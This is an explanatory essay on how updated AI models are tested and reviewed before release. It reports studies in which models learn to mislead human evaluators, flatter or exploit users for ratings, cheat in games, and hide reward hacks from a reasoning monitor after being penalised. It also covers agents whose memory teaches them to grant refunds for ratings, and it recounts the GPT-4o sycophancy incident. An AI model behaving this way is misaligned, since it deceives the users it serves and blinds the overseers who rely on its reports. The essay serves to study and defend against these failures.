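*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports an experiment with real people. The models either answered questions about a long passage and argued for their answers, or wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program. The 35 people who judged answers had experience with such reading tasks, and the 10 who judged programs were students who knew Python well. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

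For questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of this task and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval after training, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs they approved |
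|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved. The last column compares only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending longer on them and writing more tests, but some wrong programs passed every test they wrote. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions. When answering questions, the model became better at inventing plausible-sounding evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. When the team instead rewarded correctness, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often.

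*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, raises a serious objection to the experiment. They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to their first few hundred before the question-answering model saw them. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models never saw the passage. Neither had the information to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could only make the answers more persuasive.

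Chandna and colleagues re-ran training for the general reward with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. They attribute the original effect to the missing text. But when they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the gaming did not return, so the older model or one of the other changes must have mattered too.

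They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and didn't re-run the task-specific reward or the programming task. For the programming task, the study's code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often lack the time to check a source. But their paper doesn't mention this and presents the set-up as standard practice.

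The experiment is therefore weak evidence that RLHF normally teaches models to mislead people. It is better evidence about the narrower case where neither the model nor its judge has the facts, which can easily arise at a support desk. If neither the assistant nor the customer can see the delivery system, a confident guess about a parcel will earn better ratings than an admission that the assistant doesn't know.

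### Simulated users and real ones

The main objection to Williams and colleagues' work is that no real person gave any of the ratings. The researchers instructed language models to play users with particular weaknesses, which the assistant then exploited. They concede that one setting, in which users enjoy a harmful action and then rate the assistant more highly, is unrealistic for most people. Simulated feedback is also much cleaner than real feedback. Li and colleagues found that 97.0% of simulated tasks had feedback that was relevant, specific and usable in every respect they checked, compared with only 50.4% of tasks from real users. Real users' uneven feedback would make it harder for a model to learn whom to flatter.

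Williams and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't require typical users to be gameable, because the 2% result shows that a small minority is enough. Repeating the experiment on real people would be expensive, and for drug use or self-destructive behaviour it could be unethical. They also cite the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. They consider it a conservative estimate, because gaming an unknown annotator should be harder than gaming a user who reveals a lot. This part of the reply is now much weaker because of the flaws later found in that study. Carroll, who had led the work on simulated users with Williams, was one of the people who found them.

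The first part of the reply is still correct. Noise slows learning, but it doesn't remove a consistent preference. In a product with a million conversations a week, 2% is 20,000 conversations. If only half of those contained usable feedback, they would still supply 10,000 examples a week.

Evidence from live products is thin but consistent with this. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in production systems, and the best-known case of flattery is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. At Meta, by contrast, Nie and colleagues gave users' reactions only a small part in training. They found these reactions noisy even after extensive filtering, and they consider it an open question how to use them well in reinforcement learning. They based their main reward on trained annotators' preferences and used only two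 user signals, the thumbs up and the continued conversation, to select training examples.

This didn't prevent all over-optimisation. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta tested eight new versions on random groups of users for a week each, and all but version 12 increased engagement. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%, while one trained on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the user test, a measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Meta now treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and tries to keep such rates below 65%.

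Version 12 failed because it scored well on the reward model but did not please users. Feedback gaming would be harder to catch, because a version that kept people talking by flattering them would please users too, raise engagement in the weekly test, and pass. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, which Nie and colleagues count as an improvement. It may well be one, but neither that figure nor the engagement figures show whether the companion became warmer or more flattering.

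## Testing an updated model before release

Meta's week-long user tests were part of a release gate, the tests and decisions that determine whether an updated model is released to users. Jackson and colleagues describe a gate with fewer steps at Cursor, made up of fixed tests that include the company's own CursorBench. A gate with more steps can catch more of the failures described so far, though each step catches only some of them.

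### Before customers see the candidate

The online shop would first freeze the candidate by saving an exact copy of the model, its instructions and any stored memory, and allowing no further changes. Without this step, the shop could test one model and release another, though freezing detects nothing by itself. Each later candidate needs its own tests, because a pass may not carry over. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of a model's answers alone can guarantee how the model will behave after another update.

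Next the shop checks the new training data. If customers opened 1,000 tickets and only 850 have rewards, the gap suggests selective labels, and importance weighting may correct part of it. A rising share of discarded examples would have pointed to Composer's broken tool calls. The shop can also count how many entries a model wrote and how many customers have stopped writing in. But the shop can't tell from these counts why customers left or whether a reward was deserved.

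The next step is to run fixed tests, which give every version the same stored tasks. These tests can reveal that a candidate can no longer handle a refund, or that it has lost rare topics after training on machine-written text. They don't measure how customers react, and they miss any behaviour whose trigger isn't among the tasks, such as the harmful advice that Williams and colleagues' model gave only to vulnerable users.

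A fixed test can check for proxy gaming directly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added chances to cheat to 21 text games, such as a hidden file with the solution or a bug in the game's code. Software records each time a model uses one, so a win by cheating isn't mistaken for an honest win. Across 12 models and four kinds of cheating, models cheated in 17% of runs on average. They generally cheated more as the games got harder, and instructions forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

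Short tests can miss this behaviour. Three models played Wordle ten times in a row with a memory of earlier games. They often played several games before using the hidden answer, but after cheating once they almost always did it again. Roth and colleagues also found that a model's cheating in one setting didn't predict its cheating in another. A test like theirs would have caught Composer's broken tool calls only if its designers had thought to give the model a chance to make them.

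The last step before release is a *shadow run*, in which the candidate receives copies of live requests but customers see only the current model's replies. Live requests may include questions that the stored tests lack, and the shop can see whether the candidate passes more tickets to staff, asks more questions or breaks more tool calls than the current model. The shop has to stop the candidate from acting, or both models might refund the same customer. A shadow run can't measure performativity, departures or the appeal of flattery, because customers never see the candidate's replies and even their follow-up messages respond to the current model.

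### Release to a small random group

The shop now gives the candidate to perhaps 5% of customers, chosen at random, and runs an A/B test against the rest. This limits the damage from a bad version and is the first step that can detect how customers react. If the candidate invites people to write again and they reopen more tickets, the comparison will show it.

Releasing the update to 5% of customers may not reveal effects that depend on scale. The staffing planner from the first example schedules fewer people when the assistant closes more tickets, but it will hardly respond to a change that affects so few customers, so that hidden feedback loop would show up only after full release.

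The comparison also depends on what the shop measures. Suppose the current version solves 80% of problems, and 80% of its tickets stay closed. The candidate has learned to make tickets hard to reopen, so 90% stay closed, but it solves only 76% of problems. An A/B test scored on closed tickets would show a ten-point gain. That gain is real, and testing more customers would measure it more precisely, but would not reveal the four-point drop in problems solved.

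In Skalse and colleagues' notation, such a test estimates J_proxy(new) − J_proxy(old). Training has already pushed the new model to raise J_proxy, and gaming means raising J_proxy while J_true stays the same or falls. The exploit therefore passes the test because it raises J_proxy, which is also why training favoured it.

The shop can expose the exploit only with a measure it didn't use in training. Phone calls to customers would provide one, but they cost more than log entries, so the shop will have fewer. A standard statistical test would detect the fall from 80% to 76% only 58% of the time with 1,000 calls in each group, and 86% of the time with 2,000.

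Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the signals in Composer 1.5's A/B test were also used to compute the training reward. If they were, the improvement shows that training worked but is weaker evidence that programmers were better off.

### Holdout groups and rollback

After full release, the shop can keep a holdout group on an older version for months. This gives slow effects time to appear and separates shifts caused by the model from outside changes.

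The shop has to count everyone it assigned to each group, including people who have left. In the earlier example, departures raised the score to 84%, but the assistant solved 760 problems instead of 800 for every 1,000 customers assigned, each of whom had one problem.

Holdout customers miss real improvements, and the shop has to keep the old version running. The old version also becomes easier to beat as products change. Moving the group to a newer version keeps the baseline current, but the shop can then no longer compare updates with the original.

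The shop should also be ready to *roll back*, or return to an earlier version, under a rule set in advance. Slow outcomes make this harder. If the shop released a version every five hours and waited seven days to see whether tickets stayed closed, it would release 33 newer versions before the first one's results were complete. If the first version had a fault, each newer one may have inherited it, so restoring the previous version wouldn't be enough. The shop would also have to remove the faulty versions' logs from its training data, or the next candidate could learn the fault again.

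Rolling back an updated model doesn't undo all of its effects. Customers who left may not come back, just as X's users kept following the accounts that its algorithm had led them to.

### Many updates, each with a small chance of error

One candidate every five hours makes about 1,750 a year. If the gate passes 5% of harmful candidates, about 88 harmful versions reach users each year in the worst case, where every candidate is harmful. If only 1% are harmful, about 18 harmful candidates reach the gate each year, and there is still roughly a 60% chance that at least one gets through.

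These figures assume that the gate's mistakes are independent. But a gate that always misses one kind of harm will pass every candidate that has it, however well it does on average. Releasing once a week would reduce the worst case from 88 to fewer than three and leave time for slower measures, though each release would change the model more.

### Small losses that add up

Quality can also decline gradually even when every update passes the release gate. A test on limited data can't prove that two models are exactly equal, so a gate usually allows a candidate to be slightly worse than the current version. If the allowance is half a percentage point, 20 updates, which take about four days at Cursor's pace, can bring the assistant from 80% down to 70%.

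A company can win approval for a drug by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. The next company can then compare its drug with the new one, so approved drugs can get gradually worse, which drug researchers call *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in medical software. Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved only "locked" programs, which don't change after approval. That year it proposed letting makers release updates under a plan agreed in advance, but it didn't specify a rule for accepting them.

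Feng and colleagues simulated several rules. They judged models on sensitivity (the share of ill patients a model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five points and at least one rose.

In the first simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each proposal. Each proposal was an acceptable replacement for the one before it, but after two proposals, both measures were 1.25 points lower. In the second simulation, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the sensitivity of the model in use at the end. The results for specificity were almost the same.

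| Rule for approving an update | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every model approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each proposed model only with the last approved one led to a loss of about seven points over roughly nine updates. Comparing each with the first model instead prevented most of that loss. In the second simulation, the first model was weak, so later models could lose much of what their predecessors had gained and still beat it. The simulated company approved about 42 updates when it compared proposals with the first model, but only about two when it had to compare them with every approved model.

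The rule in the last row also limits how often the company approves bad updates. A test that approves bad updates 5% of the time will approve, on average, one of every 20 bad updates tested. Feng and colleagues instead set a budget that caps the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 within a window of about 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again once the test is old enough. Another version of the rule enlarges the budget whenever a model proves better than its predecessors.

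Stricter tests need more evidence, so they delay good updates. When every proposal was four points better than the model in use, average sensitivity over the whole run was 79.0% with no gate, 77.1% when the company compared proposals with the last approved model, and 75.3% under the budget.

The budget also failed when the ranking of models kept changing. Bad updates looked good at certain moments, and sensitivity averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.2% when the model was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that such methods control errors only if the data distribution stays the same, and looks for rules that can cope with shifts. A model that changes its own data breaks that condition even if nothing else shifts. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for cancer whose results would probably change what doctors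 and patients do, which might make the correct answer impossible to measure.

Keeping a holdout group on a fixed version would make accumulated losses much easier for the online shop to detect. The shop would need about 100,000 tickets in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point drop from 80%, but only about 300 in each for the ten-point drop. The shop would still need to compare candidates with its best earlier version, or it could lose later gains, as in the second simulation.

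Feng and colleagues concluded that none of their automatic rules could control errors forever without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggested a full review by experts every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. A model that changes every five hours would go through about 3,500 versions in two years.

### How a test set wears out

Reusing test questions makes their results less trustworthy, even if nobody cheats. If 100 candidates would each solve 80% of all possible questions and are tested on the same 1,000, luck typically moves a score up or down by about 1.3 points. If the candidates make unrelated mistakes, the top scorer will get about 83%, although it is no better than the others. It would score about 80% on 1,000 new questions.

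At one candidate every five hours, 100 candidates take three weeks. Successive versions of one model share many of their mistakes, so their scores differ less by luck than in this example. But each new version also starts from an earlier winner, which lets lucky gains accumulate. Engineers make the test unreliable sooner when they study the questions the model failed and adjust the model until it passes.

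Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing each candidate only on data collected after it was proposed. They also point to methods for machine-learning competitions, where many teams submit models to the same test. These methods use techniques from data privacy to limit how much the results reveal about individual test cases. The methods can't evaluate an update that relies on information missing from the old test data, such as a new blood measurement.

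A support desk gets new questions every day, so it can easily replace its test questions. But earlier versions of the model have affected which customers still write in, so the test also needs some old questions from the kinds of customers the desk may have lost.

### When the gate's verdict becomes a reward

A company that finds bad behaviour in a pre-release test will want to remove it through further training. If the company uses the test result as a reward or penalty in that training, the result becomes another proxy. The next version can then pass either because it behaves better or because its bad behaviour is harder to detect.

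Google saw the second outcome after a mistake in training. Models such as Gemini write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

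During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

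Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start of the run. A monitor that relies on the model mentioning them could find 888 and would miss 112. If the number of hacks grew by 26%, as the signs of them did, there would be 1,260 at the end, and the monitor could find 801 and would miss 459. Its count would fall by about a tenth while the real number rose by about a quarter. Dragan and Popa give this run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

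Rejecting candidates can have a similar effect without any penalty. If the shop slightly retrains each rejected candidate and tests it again, a fault with a 5% chance of passing each time has about an even chance of getting through within 14 attempts, which would take three days at Cursor's pace. The repeated testing becomes an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, and it selects for faults that the test can't detect.

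The shop can still act on what it finds by correcting the reward, as Cursor did with the broken calls. Once the behaviour is no longer rewarded, hiding evidence of it does less to increase the model's reward. The shop should also keep at least one test whose results it never uses to train or tune the model.

### Learning that bypasses the gate

Some systems change their behaviour without producing a new version to test. For example, an AI agent can save notes on past tasks and read them before starting new ones, while the model's adjustable numbers, or *weights*, stay the same. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself through its memory, weights, tools or workflow.

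In one experiment, a coding agent worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code on a safety benchmark, and 0.6% of the requests succeeded. With the summaries in its memory, it refused 54.4%, and 20.6% succeeded.

Memory can also produce proxy gaming. In a simulated service desk that ran for 100 rounds, Shao and colleagues gave the agent ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until a sudden collapse at round 60. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began treating refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Ten questions are too few to measure the size of the collapse precisely, but a gate that approved this agent at round 50 would not have detected it.

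In 40 more cases, the team wrote the agents' histories themselves. One history led a medical agent to reassure a patient with a gunshot wound and recommend deep breathing. Across models, agents chose a harmful shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average, but never when they had no memory. Telling them to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the average to 51.4%. The same approach raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original level. The team designed the 40 histories to tempt the agents, so these rates don't estimate how often live products fail.

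A company could include an agent's memory in the pre-release test by freezing it along with the model, testing the two together and holding back new entries until the next test. But the agent would then no longer learn immediately, which is much of its appeal. If every customer has a separate memory, there would also be a different combination of model and memory for each customer, and the company could test only a sample of them.

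### When evaluations expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues more broadly that evaluation results describe the model as it was when tested, so they gradually go out of date if the model's weights keep changing as it learns from users.

One of its examples is a coding assistant that passes a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests. Some users object when it refuses and say they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. An assistant that learns from user satisfaction will therefore start to give in more often, even though nobody has attacked it. Continuous testing might not solve the problem, because the assistant could learn from the tests how to pass them.

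The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes memory from weights. Memory is easier to repair because a developer can delete a harmful document, while nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. But a change in memory can still invalidate an old evaluation, since the coding agent's refusals fell by 45 points with no change in its weights.

Cursor avoids part of the problem by testing each version before release. But each evaluation covers a model that may be in use for only five hours, and slow effects on users take much longer to appear.

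### Drift limits and update logs

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes several remedies and acknowledges that none is fully developed. One is a *drift limit*, which triggers a new evaluation when a model has moved too far from the state that testers approved. As with bio-creep, the result depends on which version is the baseline. If the assistant loses half a point per update, a two-point limit triggers at the fifth update when measured from the approved version, but never triggers when measured from the previous one.

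Drift limits work best when a model changes gradually. Shao and colleagues trained models for 200 steps on tasks the models had created themselves and checked safety every ten steps. Safety scores trended downwards throughout, so a drift limit could have stopped training partway. The refund agent, by contrast, changed suddenly after one rewarded mistake.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. The model that encouraged only the 20 vulnerable users among 1,000 changed 2% of its replies, while a harmless new greeting might change all of them. Nor will a limit on the model's behaviour detect a change in its customers.

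An update log records what a model learned from and when. It helps most after something has gone wrong. Shao and colleagues used the refund agent's log to find the probable cause, and the shop could use a similar log to identify which version to restore. A log prevents harm only if someone reads it in time and recognises the danger. In another of their experiments, a search for better ways to organise a coding agent's work settled on the innocent-looking procedure of writing three solutions and then combining them into one answer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the final step favoured more detailed solutions, including harmful ones.

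Another model can do some of the reviewing. In Shi, Wang and colleagues' *ANCHOR* (2026), an outside language model reviews the steps of a self-training system, logs its comments and adds a summary to the instructions for later steps. Self-training alone raised one coding model's average attack success rate on safety tests from 18.2% to 21.1%, but with the reviewer the rate ended at 16.2%. For a smaller model, self-training alone raised the rate from 15.6% to 24.1%, and with the reviewer it still rose to 22.5%. Reviewing more often brought diminishing returns. The reviewer's approval can't serve as an independent test because its comments influence training. Shi and colleagues measured these results on separate benchmarks.

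## Human review and approval of updates

People can also review updates, and they may notice faults that nobody thought to test for. At the online shop, they could take part in four ways.

Some reviewers could *label outcomes* by phoning customers or reading finished tickets and recording whether the assistant solved the problem, which the shop's script can't determine from a ticket's closed status. Others could *inspect samples* of the candidate's replies without a fixed list of faults to look for. A person who reads 100 replies might notice that the assistant has started to sound pushy, which an automatic test would miss if its designers hadn't expected it.

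Someone also has to *decide on release*. A script can compare a score with a threshold, but if customers like a candidate model and experienced staff don't, a person has to judge which evidence matters more and answer for the result. Managers or a regulator can also *approve kinds of change in advance*. They might allow nightly retraining on new tickets but require a separate decision before the assistant can issue refunds. They set these limits before anyone sees a promising score and wants to relax them, and routine updates can then go ahead without a meeting.

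Good work in one of these roles doesn't make up for a mistake in another. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong with an update to ChatGPT, and the company released it anyway.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release.

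OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately, combined them in one model and tested that model before launch. Training used several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and answers that users liked.

The April update changed how the model used people's feedback and its memory of earlier conversations, and added newer data. It also included an extra reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and in some cases memory made the sycophancy worse.

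For a hypothetical example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary reward and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. The flattering answer scores higher once ratings make up more than a third. Now suppose two changes each raise the weight of ratings by 15 percentage points. Tested alone, each would look safe, because it raises the weight only to 25% and the honest answer still scores higher. Together they raise it to 40%, and the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

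The combined model then went through OpenAI's release gate.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stored tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Passed |
| Expert testing | Staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some felt that it was slightly off |
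| A/B test on a small group | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems. The company had to choose between the good results and the testers' impressions, and it launched because of the positive signals from users.

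Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The update, known inside the company as HH, was one of a handful of finalists. Users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day, which had become an important measure of success. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly.

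The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the release, which, if true, means the testers had already identified the problem.

OpenAI started the release on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it the next day. Users quickly complained. When one user jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

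The rollback restored a version from late March but didn't remove all of the flattery. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because doing so would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

### Why the warning didn't stop the release

The testers noticed a problem that the other checks had missed, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this the company's biggest mistake.

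The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it appeared, because it counted thumbs up and thumbs down, and training had just added a reward based on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to flatter people for ratings would probably do well in the test. Of the results in the table, only the testers' opinion depended neither on users' approval nor on a list of tests that left out sycophancy.

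Even so, it's hard for a company to reject an update because testers feel uneasy when its measurements favor release. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, estimates that OpenAI's process produces hundreds of signals before a release. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates are harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the harmful ones and 10% of the others. For every 100 updates, they would raise about 12 or 13 alarms, only three of them justified. A manager who ignored every alarm would be right about three times in four, and might conclude that the testers worry too much.

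Holding back every update that worries reviewers would still make sense if one harmful release does more damage than about three unnecessary delays, which seems likely for a product with 500 million users. OpenAI could also have kept the update in its small test group while it built a test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

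The case doesn't show how reliable expert testers are in general, because OpenAI's account doesn't include how often they had doubts about earlier updates or how often those doubts proved correct.

### What OpenAI has done since

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

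In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in how it uses feedback. That could catch advice that people come to regret, but it could also reward a chatbot for making people depend on it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating than earlier models and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns over long conversations. OpenAI also began searching conversations for signs of suicidal intent, which it hadn't done before the April update.

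The commercial pressure remained in October, when the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Some people had become attached to the old model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when about 0.1% of users still chose it every day, and that many of them objected, partly because they found the newer model cold.

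Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI's review has improved. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit from April 2026, tested ChatGPT models in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. It found that a model reached through the same programming interface behaved in the opposite way two months later, and concluded that outside audits depend on companies disclosing their updates. None of these accounts describes a later launch being stopped because testers had doubts.

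### Does a human in the loop make updating safe?

Human review is an effective safeguard only if reviewers can recognise a bad output even when a machine recommends it. *Automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, makes them less likely to do so. Most of the recent evidence of this bias comes from medicine.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

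In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these cases (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Training in AI doesn't necessarily protect people from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. About 70% of them did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, and NEJM Clinician reports that this group reasoned significantly worse. Explanations may not help either. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour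 and colleagues found that systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations.

In some settings, AI advice does more harm than good. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above 25%. They changed their answer to match the AI's in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

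A larger study had more favourable results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted the AI's error and became less accurate in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so this happened in about one in ten of the cases where it could. The same pathologists would probably make more of these mistakes with a less accurate model.

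These people all judged individual cases, not whether to release a model. A reviewer of an update has more time and can compare versions. But the reviewer often sees the candidate's good test scores alongside its replies, and those scores might make a bad reply look acceptable, as the citations did for the physicians. Training may also have made the candidate better at persuading reviewers, as in the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues.

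In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. In his view, requiring it anyway creates a false sense of security, makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable, and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

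Green mainly criticizes rules for officials who handle individual cases, but the demand for evidence applies equally to release reviews. The shop could give its reviewers some candidate updates with deliberate faults. If they caught only three out of ten, the review would still be useful, but the shop would know not to rely on it.

None of this means companies should drop human reviewers. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians were more accurate with the AI than without it. But adding a person doesn't guarantee better results than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* describes two trials, one on treatment decisions and one on diagnosis, in which physicians working with AI did better than physicians with conventional resources, but not necessarily better than the AI by itself.

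### Expert labels on a random sample

OpenAI's April test had no measure of quality independent of what users liked. Experts can provide one by judging a random sample of conversations. At the support desk, they would check the assistant's claims against the order database and record whether each problem was solved. They would notice if the assistant promised a refund that nobody issued, even if the customer gave the reply a thumbs up.

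The sample has to be random because complaints and ratings come only from people who chose to give them. Experts should also record their verdicts before seeing the customer's rating or any automatic score, so that neither influences them. As with any independent test, the shop shouldn't train on the results.

Finding rare harms requires large samples. If 2% of conversations are harmful, the shop has to review about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. For the same chance of including one such user, reviewers would have to check about 4,300 people, which would take around 360 hours at five minutes each.

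A company can sample risky conversations more heavily, such as those that mention illness or debt, and use importance weighting to correct the overall rate, as with the patrol data. It still needs to sample some conversations at random, because the rule for spotting risky ones will miss dangers its designers didn't foresee.

Experts also make mistakes, which matter most when harm is rare. Suppose reviewers flag 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 20 of them harmful, they would flag 16 harmful conversations and 49 harmless ones. If an update doubled the number of harmful conversations to 40, the number of flagged conversations would rise only from 65 to 80. A second reviewer could check the flagged conversations. If that reviewer had the same error rates and made mistakes independently of the first, about 15 flags would remain before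 the update, and 13 of them would be correct.

### How fast can people review?

Reading 150 conversations at five minutes each takes 12.5 hours. If the shop released a version every five hours and reviewed each one this way, it would need about 12 full-time reviewers, who would have to work in parallel to finish before the next version was ready. With one release a week, the review would take about a third of one person's time.

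The shop could also release small updates automatically and have people review one version a week. About 33 versions would then reach customers between reviews. If the reviewers found a serious fault, the shop could return to the last version they had approved. This would limit how long a fault could last, but it wouldn't protect customers affected before the review.

Slower releases don't guarantee better review. OpenAI had made only five major updates in about a year, and within two days of the full release, users noticed a problem that the A/B test had missed. Extra time helps if reviewers use it to collect a different kind of evidence, such as expert labels or interviews with people who have used the model for several weeks.

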